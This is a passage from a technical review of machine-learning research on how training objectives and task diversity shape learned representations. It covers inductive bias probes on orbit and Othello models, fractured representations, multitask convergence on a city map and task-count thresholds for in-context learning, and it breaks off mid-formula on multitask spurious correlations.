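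One representation can therefore have tight classes for several tasks. This helps reconcile the two sides, because collapse along one task's axis helps that task and need not remove the features of another. But the networks in these experiments were trained without class labels. Training a classifier does less to preserve variation that its labels ignore, and experiments by Kornblith and colleagues suggest that some losses suppress much of it.

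### Varying class count and collapse independently

Kornblith and colleagues varied collapse with the number of classes fixed, while Galanti and colleagues varied the number of classes and let collapse change with it. A clearer test would vary both, using images with 100 fine labels merged into 2, 10 or 50 training classes so that every network sees the same images. One could train networks at several temperatures for each number of classes, then compare networks with the same measured collapse and similar accuracy relative to chance.

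The probes should cover new classes of the same kind, finer distinctions within a training class, and a property unrelated to the training classes, such as wing colour. If collapse causes the harm, accuracy on the finer distinctions should fall as collapse increases, regardless of the number of training classes. If the cause is too few prediction targets, accuracy should depend mainly on the number of training classes, even between equally collapsed networks. Measuring the spread along the axis that separates each new task's classes, as well as the total spread, would show whether a network that fails has lost the difference between those classes or still represents it, but weakly compared with other variation.

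## Does a single prediction objective recover the laws behind the data?

Next-step prediction is a single objective, but it constrains a representation far more than a few class labels do. If representations are narrow because training has too few targets, a model trained on next-step prediction should come much closer to the rules that generate its data. Planetary motion is a natural test case. Kepler found that planets' orbits are ellipses, which let him predict their positions but not calculate the forces on them. Newton's laws explained the same orbits and also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits had learned Newton's laws.

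### The inductive bias probe

Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a model generalises from a few examples instead of what a classifier can read from its features. The experimenter first postulates a world model, which consists of a set of states and a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). In a board game, x could be the list of moves so far and φ(x) the resulting board. The probe then has three steps:

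1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
3. Repeat with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples.

The predictions need not be correct, since the label of a state that is missing from the dataset is arbitrary. What matters is which inputs the model treats alike. Let m_D(x) be its prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two measures are

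R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ),

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB (respecting states) is high if the model gives the same answer to inputs in the same state, and D-IB (distinguishing states) is high if it gives different answers to inputs in different states.

For example, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and moves one position right (R) or left (L) at each step. The sequences R and RLR both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. In four datasets, the labels for positions 2 and 3 are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), respectively. The table shows what three hypothetical learners might predict after training on each dataset.

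| What the learner uses | R | RLR | RR | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The position | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing (same answer for all) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether there was more than one move | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Even the ideal learner has a D-IB of 0.5, because two random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. For continuous quantities, they compare the model's predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state.

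A linear probe can find many quantities in one representation without showing which ones the model relies on. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem, but a model that represents the state may still score low on it because the model generalises using something else.

### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn the planets' positions into sequences of tokens, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. The model predicted new orbits with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets don't move.

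In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe showed little sign that the model relied on this state. The model often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

Next, they fine-tuned the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as F = G·m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. They then searched for a short formula that fit the predicted forces, a method called symbolic regression. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three did not include distance. When an oracle predicted the forces from the true state, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

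Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but this may read too much into the formulas. The five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, and a search for short formulas will give unstable results if no short formula fits. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the predictions follow no simple law than that they follow a different law in each sample.

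The task is also inherently difficult because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, and its path around a much heavier sun gives almost no information about that mass. Vafa and colleagues eased this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, although it did have the force decreasing with distance.

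### Positions on a line and Othello boards

The line example above is a small version of another of their experiments, in which models learned to predict random moves along a line of two to five positions. With five positions, every model's top prediction was always a legal move, but probe scores fell as the number of positions rose. The transformer had an R-IB of 0.483 and a D-IB of 0.677, compared with 0.782 and 0.921 for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary.

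In Othello, two players place tiles on a 64-square board. After training on 20 million games, all the models chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. The table compares them with networks of the same design that started the small labelling tasks from random weights. The last column gives accuracy on a new task, deciding whether the board has more black or white tiles.

| Architecture | R-IB, untrained → pretrained | D-IB, untrained → pretrained | New task, untrained → pretrained |
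|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores also transfer better. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, without signs, between this ratio and performance on three new tasks. However, their published scores imply that a higher ratio went with lower accuracy on all three tasks, with a correlation of about −0.96 on the task of comparing the numbers of tiles along the edge. This is largely because the untrained RNN was among the worst models at every task, yet its near-perfect D-IB gives it a ratio of about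 23, while no other model exceeds 5. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

The problem is clearest in the transformer. Pretraining left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, but raised its accuracy on the new task by 20 points. Learning to predict moves evidently gave it features that help with other questions about the board, even though it did not generalise according to the state of the board when it had only 100 examples.

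The models seem to generalise by the set of legal next moves, which is closer to their training objective. Different boards can allow the same next moves, and a model trained to predict a legal move needs to know only what those moves are. All five models treated such boards more alike than boards with different legal moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for other pairs. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

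This fits Zhang and Bottou's view that training keeps what the objective rewards. It is also similar to a theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that an agent pursuing only immediate goals need not have a world model. A transformer can look back at every earlier move at each step, so it doesn't need to carry a complete board from one step to the next, even though a long game eventually depends on the whole board.

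### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to three features of the experiment's design. One was the division of space into bins. Each bin starts with a random list of numbers as its embedding, so nothing tells the model that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the published model, a linear readout of the embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. A model can't calculate a force reliably without knowing distances. (Later layers may contain better coordinates, since the model's predictions were nearly perfect.)

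In experiments with simple waves, the quality of this map depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate.

The choice of loss mattered too. A model can avoid bins by taking coordinates as ordinary numbers and minimising the squared error of its next-position predictions. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that when the model continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding a little random noise to the input positions during training. With the best noise level, these models predicted more accurately than the best models with bins, whatever the amount of data.

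Neither change was enough to produce a Newtonian model. That depended on context length, the number of earlier positions the model can use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t), where a = −GM·r/|r|³.

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend due to gravity. A model that receives only two positions has to calculate this bend, which is the force per unit of mass. A model that receives 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Linear probes found both solutions:

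| Context length | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |

Each model therefore represented fairly well what the other represented almost exactly. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so although their results show that the force is easy to read from the short-context model, they do not show that the model would apply Newton's law to a new task.

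Their data were also simpler. The sun had the same mass in every orbit, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position. A context of two positions is the right length only because that mass is constant. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten, and the model would need at least three positions to infer it from how sharply the path bends.

Still, next-step prediction alone does not easily explain these results. Two models learned to predict the next position from the same kind of data, but one came to represent forces and the other ellipses. Simplicity bias does not predict which representation a model will learn, because Newton's law is the shorter formula, but the ellipse is evidently easier or more useful for a transformer with a long context.

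The objective is also partly responsible. Models with longer contexts predicted more accurately, so next-step prediction favours the ellipse when the context is long enough to fit one. Liu and colleagues recovered the force by making the context too short to fit an ellipse, which they knew to do because they already knew that Newton's laws are local in time. The ellipse is exactly right for one planet and a fixed sun, so it is not a shortcut on these data. It would fail if a large second planet pulled the first off its ellipse, but the training data contained no such cases.

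### Networks with the same outputs but different insides

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme case, in which two networks give practically the same output for every input. According to their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, training towards a fixed objective tends to produce representations that are fractured, meaning that several mechanisms do a job that one could do, and entangled, meaning that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which captures each regularity once and keeps independent regularities separate.

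A small calculation shows how fracture can stay hidden. Consider two ways to compute the absolute value of x:

y = k · [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)] and y = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x).

If k, a and b all equal 1, the two formulas give the same output for every x. If both are then trained on new examples with a slope of 2 and only positive x, the first formula changes on both sides and stays symmetrical, while the second changes only on the right. No one could have predicted this difference by testing the original outputs.

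Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. A small network generates each image by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The researchers took the network that generates a picture of a skull and used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to produce the same picture. Each pixel corresponds to one input, so they could also draw each hidden neuron's response to every input as a picture.

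In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing one weight of the bred network could open the skull's mouth, whereas similar changes to the trained network distorted the whole image.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target is more to blame than gradient descent. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry. In earlier work they cite, researchers used the same evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks toward Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

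The comparison is uneven, though, because breeders repeatedly chose among variations of a network, which favours networks whose variations look meaningful. Training only rewarded matching a single image. Another objection is that individual neurons may be the wrong units to examine, and that other axes would reveal more order. Kumar and colleagues tested this by examining other axes and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the trained network still looked disorganised.

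Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests separate mechanisms for the same arithmetic. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have acquired one general mechanism, or may just have had enough examples to cover the gaps. Correct answers alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so the hypothesis is hard to test from a large model's behaviour.

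### Whether the internal difference matters

If two networks give the same output for every input, the difference between them matters only when someone trains them further or reuses them. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) fine-tuned bred and trained networks on part of an image, for example to open the skull's mouth and close it again. After 30 cycles, the rest of the image was largely intact in the bred networks but visibly corrupted in the trained ones. Adding spare neurons to the bred networks made them forget more.

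The bred network's advantage depended on the new task. Both kinds of network forgot a lot when the target was a skull with an X painted on one side. Most of the other targets came from varying a weight of the bred network, which favors that network. It still had an advantage on two targets made with an image-editing model, although Lehman and Stanley report that not every target of this kind worked equally well.

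Other experiments suggest that gradient descent can find better-organised solutions under some conditions. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of a network's weights can be changed slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the pictured object. Removing neurons that duplicated others, then retraining, improved this score. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights left it at zero. The score also peaked at a particular depth for each image and fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks, so architecture matters, as it did for orbits.

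Kumar and colleagues had raised the possibility that good representations require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead added a second network that tries to compress the first one's activations. The first network then minimises

L_task + λ · L_aux,

where L_aux is the error left after compression and λ sets its importance. On division modulo 97, a small transformer with ordinary weight decay memorised its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. The best version of the new method needed about a twelfth as many steps, not counting the work of training the second network. As with spectral decoupling, the extra penalty made the difference, because the labels were the same.

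The most direct evidence against a general tendency towards entanglement comes from plain next-token prediction. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences from five independent hidden processes and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing marked the separate parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the model's activations, with each process in its own subspace. When the processes were not independent, models still learned to track them separately first, even though this made their predictions less accurate, and added dimensions later.

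One prediction objective can therefore separate independent factors without special regularisation, at least when the data consist of a few clean parts. The experiment tests entanglement more directly than fracture, because it shows where a transformer stores information about each process. A network could store that information in one place and still use several redundant mechanisms to update it.

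## What changes as the number of training tasks grows

Shai and colleagues varied the data behind a single objective. Varying the number of objectives requires several tasks that depend on the same underlying facts, so that any change in the representation comes from the tasks. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Core Francisco Park built such tasks from a map. Other researchers have varied the number of tasks using regression problems, random text and photographs.

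### Seven tasks about one map

The map has 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, placed on a flat plane by longitude and latitude. Park named each city with a random number and generated a million questions with answers for each of seven geometric tasks. A typical line, "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree. Small transformers learned to predict such lines character by character. The models never saw coordinates, so they could learn the cities' locations only from the answers.

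| Task | Answer | Arrangement of the cities in a network trained on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance between two cities | Threads |
| Triangle area | Area between three cities | Arcs |
| Angle | Angle formed by three cities | Flat sheet |
| Compass | One of eight directions from one city to another | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the shape formed by others | Diffuse cloud |
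| Perimeter | Length around several cities | Often a flat sheet |
| Crossing | Whether two lines between cities intersect | None, because training failed |

Linear probes could recover the coordinates from all of these networks except the one trained on the crossing task. The other six therefore held much the same information but arranged it differently. Each arrangement formed in about the first 15% of training and then hardly changed, even as accuracy kept rising.

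To compare arrangements, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table with one row per city, containing one network's features for that city, and let Y be the same table for a second network. The matrix K = XXᵀ then has an entry for every pair of cities, which measures how similarly the first network represents them, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second. After centring both matrices,

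CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and overall scale. Suppose one network places three cities at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. A second network that places them at 10, 0 and −10 gets a CKA of 1 with the first, because it has only flipped and stretched the line. One that places them at −1, 1 and 0 gets 0.25.

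As the number of training tasks grew, networks came to arrange the cities in much the same way, even when they had no task in common. Representational similarity (CKA) was as low as 0.48 between networks trained on different single tasks, but above 0.84 between networks trained on two tasks each, for every pair of combinations in the main comparison. For networks with no task in common, average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 with two or three tasks, although one earlier layer was still converging. Runs that differed only in their random seed also became more alike.

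All these networks had the same architecture, so differences in size, the concern Gröger and colleagues raised, can't have inflated the scores. Every network saw 42 million lines in training, but these were drawn from one million different lines for one task and three million for three tasks. The greater variety may account for part of the convergence.

The result agrees with the multitask scaling hypothesis, that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. It is less directly related to the task diversity bound, which concerns features that the training tasks don't require. A single task was usually enough for a network to represent both coordinates, so adding a second mainly narrowed the range of formats the network could use. With all seven tasks, the format was so regular that the two main directions of variation in the representation formed a recognisable world map, even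 without a probe.

The crossing task is the clearest case of one task helping another. Networks failed to learn it when trained on it alone, but learned it when trained on it together with any one of the other six tasks. Park suggests that training on the other task gives the network a representation of the coordinates, which it can then use for crossing. If so, this is the opposite of gradient starvation, in which learning an easier feature shrinks the gradient for learning a harder one.

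### Adding new cities by fine-tuning

Park then fine-tuned the network trained on all seven tasks to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis. The new data was 100,000 lines about Atlantis from one task, mixed with some of the original data to prevent forgetting. If the network stores one position per city and every task uses it, learning the new positions through one task should be enough for all the others.

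Whether this happened depended on the task. Fine-tuning on angles made the network much better at all the other tasks involving Atlantis, while fine-tuning on distances improved only distances. Networks trained only on distances had also been the least similar to the other single-task networks. In general, fine-tuning on one task tended to help more with another if the networks trained on each task alone had been more similar. This is surprising, because the network being fine-tuned had learned all the tasks together.

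Park next fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks. Pairs that included distance often did worse on a test than the better of their two tasks alone, even though a pair had twice as many lines about Atlantis. Park also fitted a probe for coordinates to ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis to see where the model had placed the new cities. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the pair included distance than when it didn't.

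When Park included the new cities in the original training, the probe placed them as accurately as any others, so the location of Atlantis was not the obstacle. A network with about four times as many parameters also generalised worse when the pair included distance. Park hypothesises that gradient descent on distances stores new cities in directions of the representation that the other tasks do not use. The network may therefore use one shared map to answer questions but not update that map when it learns. Similarly, the two formulas for absolute value described earlier gave identical outputs until further training made them differ.

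Park cautions that the findings are correlational and does not claim that making the distance networks more like the others would remove the problem. The evidence that the distance task does harm is stronger than the evidence for why, because Park deliberately trained with and without it. The explanation rests on a single divergent task, and some other property of distance might be responsible. Timing also seems to matter, since distance did no visible harm as one of the seven original tasks. This makes the result relevant to continual reinforcement learning, where an agent learns tasks one after another.

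### How many tasks it takes to stop memorising

Seven tasks are too few to show whether a network learns a general method or just a list of tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used up to about a million tasks to study in-context learning, in which a trained model solves a new problem from examples in its input without changing its weights.

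Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The model sees up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers x and an answer y = w·x plus noise. It has to predict each answer from the examples before it. Each training sequence uses one of M fixed weight lists, while the test tasks use new ones. Two strategies are possible.

**Memorising.** The model stores all M lists and averages them, giving list i a weight proportional to

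exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Lists that fit the examples better count for more.

**Ridge regression.** The model estimates the weights directly from the examples, as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs and y the answers. This works for any list, whether or not it occurred in training.

Suppose there is only one weight, the stored values are 1 and 3, and the true value is 2.4. After ten examples with x = 1, y = 2.4 and σ² = 0.25, memorising gives an estimate of 3.00 and ridge regression gives 2.34. On the training tasks, however, no method can achieve a lower loss than memorising, so the objective favors it.

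With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising strategy and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. To find the turning point, Raventós and colleagues trained the model on more sequences from the same tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the model less like ridge regression and harmed generalisation, while with 32,768 or more it made the model more like ridge regression and improved generalisation.

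Above the threshold, the model solves new tasks because it does not fully minimise its training loss. This is an unusual case for the view that networks keep what the objective rewards, since the objective here rewards memorising the list of training tasks. At the threshold, the memorising strategy still did much worse on new tasks than the transformer. A version that blurred the stored tasks by the best possible amount also did worse, so the density of the list can't explain the result.

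The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 weights to about 65,000 for 32. This is much slower than the exponential growth in the number of lists needed to fill the space. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or width raised it. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

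When the total number of training examples is fixed, adding tasks leaves fewer examples for each one. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) tests this trade-off by spreading 1.2 million training prompts over 24 to 192 tasks. More tasks narrowed the accuracy gap between training tasks and new tasks in both models tested. The model with fixed features became less accurate on the training tasks, while the model that learned its features mainly became more accurate on new ones.

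### Whether the general solution lasts

A model that has found the general solution can later lose it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which give the probability of each next state from the current one. A model can use the general solution, which estimates those probabilities from the sequence it is given, or it can memorise the training chains and work out which one produced the sequence.

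Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the memorising circuit forms before the general one, and the model never generalises. Between the two, the general circuit forms first, but with enough training the model memorises the chains and gets worse at new ones. Above the second, the model seems unable to store the chains reliably, and they hypothesise that it then stays general indefinitely. This would explain why a larger model can need more tasks, since it has more capacity to memorise them. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) likewise reports that the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

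Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated how much data each strategy needs. In their artificial corpus, every document has one of D topics, and a topic is a set of probabilities for K words. For a topic it has never seen, the best estimate of a word's probability after t words is

(number of times the word has appeared + 1) / (t + K).

With 32 possible words, a word that has appeared 5 times among the first 28 therefore gets a probability of 6/60, or 10%. The amount of data needed to learn this rule depends on K but not on the number of topics. Memorising the topics requires estimating D(K − 1) probabilities, and the average excess loss of an ideal learner is about

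D(K − 1) / (2NT)

after N documents of T words each. With 512 topics and 32 words, an excess loss of 0.01 takes about 800,000 words of training text, and with ten times as many topics it takes ten times as much. More topics therefore lengthen the period in which the general rule is the better one available, but a sufficiently large and well-trained model must specialise in the end. The losses of trained transformers followed this formula closely, without any fitted constants.

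On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may partly reflect how long they trained and how large their model was. When they trained the small model for four times the usual length, the threshold did not move. That rules out a slight shortage of training but not a switch even later in training, and they acknowledge that their results come from finite runs with a falling learning rate.

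### Tasks that share some of their structure

The number of tasks doesn't measure how the tasks are related. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) again used regression but drew the hidden weights from two groups. Each group uses only some directions in weight space, and the groups share some of them. Using a simplified transformer with linear attention, they compared this setup with a single group that uses all of the two groups' directions equally.

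Kim and colleagues found that mixing several kinds of regression shortens the long plateau at the start of training, when the loss barely moves. One proposed explanation considers a model that sees two groups of tasks equally often. A direction shared by both groups carries twice as much signal as one that belongs to a single group, so it grows twice as fast from the small initial weights. As it grows, it raises a scaling factor common to all directions, and the model then learns the remaining ones quickly.

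Let s be the number of shared directions, u the number of unshared ones, and κ = s/(s + u/2). For very small initial weights, the length of the plateau relative to that of the single group is approximately

ρ(κ) = (1 + κ) / (1 + √κ).

With 4 shared and 8 unshared directions, κ is 0.5 and the plateau is 12% shorter. The largest possible saving is about 17%, at κ ≈ 0.17. There is no saving if the groups share nothing (κ = 0) or everything, so diversity speeds up training only when the tasks partly overlap. The derivation assumes a particular relation between the growth rates, but simulations agree with it. In a small GPT-2, training on two kinds of regression also reduced the loss on the shared part first.

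Overlap is not necessary for generalisation in this model. With long enough prompts, the trained model solves new tasks anywhere in the span of the training directions, including combinations of the two groups that never occurred in training. Outside the span it fails by a predictable amount. If the training directions span q dimensions and the new tasks lie at an angle θ to them, the added error is

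q · sin²θ.

With q = 10, an angle of 30° adds 2.5 to the error, and at 90° the error is 10, which is no better than always answering zero. In tests, GPT-2's error also rose as the tasks moved out of the span. This is the span condition from the theory of shared representations, applied to an algorithm that the model runs on its input.

For a model that can memorise, training tasks that cover every direction are necessary but far from sufficient. Eight random weight lists almost certainly span the eight-dimensional space of Raventós and colleagues, yet their transformer needed more than 16,000 of them. Kwon and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this threshold. The difference is probably that they drew endless new weights from each group, which left no fixed list to memorise, and that linear attention is too simple to store a long list.

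### Few-shot benchmarks with little diversity

Nobody knows the hidden directions in photographs, so researchers need another way to measure diversity. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) proposed one for few-shot benchmarks, where a typical task is to distinguish five new classes using five labelled images of each. Miranda, Wang and colleagues wanted to know why ordinary pretraining had often matched or beaten meta-learning, which trains a network specifically to adapt to new tasks.

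Their measure starts with a fixed network. For each task, they fit only its last layer and then compute, for every weight w in the network, how strongly the predicted probabilities depend on it:

F_w = E[ (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w)² ].

The resulting list of numbers serves as a fingerprint of the task. A benchmark's diversity coefficient is the average cosine distance between the fingerprints of pairs of its tasks. It is 0 if all tasks depend on the weights in the same proportions. Using 500 tasks per benchmark, Miranda and colleagues got values between 0.06 and 0.12 for the popular benchmarks MiniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, depending on the fixed network.

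Pretraining was compared with MAML, a meta-learning method, using the same architecture and optimiser and training every network to convergence. The pretrained network learned all the training classes at once, and its last layer was refitted for each new task. MAML instead trains a network's starting weights so that a few steps of gradient descent solve a new task. On MiniImageNet, pretraining reached 60.1% accuracy and MAML 62.4%, with overlapping error margins. The result was similar for networks of different widths.

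Low task diversity is a natural explanation for the equal accuracy. Learning to adapt helps only if different tasks need different features. If all tasks need nearly the same features, a single frozen representation works for all of them, and both methods adjust little more than the final decision. Miranda and colleagues show that when the tasks are identical, both methods make the same predictions as a network that does not adapt at all. Although the two networks were equally accurate, the representations in their earlier layers differed considerably, and only their final outputs were close.

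The comparison included no real benchmark with high diversity, so it could not show that diversity was the cause. In an artificial test where diversity could vary, pretraining's advantage grew as diversity rose. A follow-up on 21 benchmarks, *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* by Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), found different results. It counted accuracy differences of less than one percentage point as no difference.

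| Diversity of the benchmark | No difference | Pretraining better | MAML better | Average gap where the methods differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 20 | 19 | 0.09 standard deviations, for pretraining |
| High | 18 | 6 | 18 | 0.11 standard deviations, for MAML |

The methods look equivalent on low-diversity benchmarks only on average, because pretraining was well ahead on flowers and textures and MAML was well ahead on birds and aircraft. Ignoring which method was ahead, the typical gap was about 0.65 standard deviations on low-diversity benchmarks and 0.15 on high-diversity ones, so the methods performed more alike on the diverse benchmarks. This considerably weakens the original explanation, but leaves open why one method does so much better on some narrow benchmarks.

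The measure may be part of the problem. Every entry in a fingerprint is a square, so two fingerprints can never point in opposite directions, and their distance can approach 1 only if the tasks depend on almost entirely separate weights. Even the most diverse benchmark in the follow-up, a union of several datasets, scored only 0.19, compared with 0.12 for MiniImageNet. A single average also can't show whether the tasks cover a direction needed for a later task.

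### From small models to large ones

The thresholds in these experiments are not estimates for large models. In the regression experiments, the threshold was about eight times higher for the larger transformer than for the smaller one, and it rose with task complexity. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks, so it is impossible to tell whether a given corpus lies above a threshold. A language model may also be on both sides of a threshold at once, with enough data to memorise common kinds of text but not rare ones.

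Park's seven tasks are also unusually well matched. They all depend on the same two coordinates, so two tasks were enough to bring the representations close together. Tasks in a real corpus share much less, so convergence would presumably take more tasks and might be less complete. Park tested one architecture on one kind of data and therefore calls the support for the multitask scaling hypothesis partial.

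The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to other settings than their size. In experiments with each of regression, Markov chains and random topics, more training on a small set of tasks could make a transformer worse at new ones, and a larger set delayed or prevented this. A larger corpus of the same kinds of text may therefore not have the same effect as a more varied one.

Something like the Atlantis problem may also occur in large models. Park cites studies in which language models used new information better when it was in their prompts than when they had learned it through fine-tuning. Those studies did not examine whether the new information was represented in separate directions, as it was on the map. Testing this in a language model would be harder, because no one has a complete list of the tasks that should use a new fact.

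## When added tasks bring new shortcuts or slow later learning

An added task can do harm if it repeats what the others already cover, as the nine extra questions about shape did, or if it is introduced at the wrong time, as Park's distance task was. Useful, well-timed tasks can also do harm. One task may require a feature that then serves as a shortcut for another, and a pool of narrow datasets can contain a correlation that none of them has separately. In reinforcement learning, varied tasks can make later ones harder to learn, and they may favour a strategy aimed at the reward itself.

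### Features learned for one task become shortcuts for another

Suppose a network is trained to detect both cows and pastures in photographs. The pasture task forces it to represent the background. If most cows in the training photographs stand in pastures, the output for cows can use that background feature too. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* that training on several tasks makes this kind of shortcut more likely. They call whatever links the two labels a label-label confounder. Here it could be the region where the photographs were taken, and in photographs from another region the labels could be linked differently or not at all.

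Let y_a be +1 for a cow and −1 otherwise, let y_b be the same for a pasture, and let the two labels agree in a share m of the photographs. Hu and colleagues assume that each task has its own feature with a normal distribution. To get numbers, suppose that the animal feature F_a has mean y_a, the background feature F_b has mean y_b, both have variance 1, and each label is equally often +1 and −1. The best possible estimate of the log-odds of a cow is then

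2F_a + log{ [m·e^(F_b) + (1 − m)·e^(−F_b)] / [(1 − m)·e^(F_b) + m·e^(−F_b)] }.

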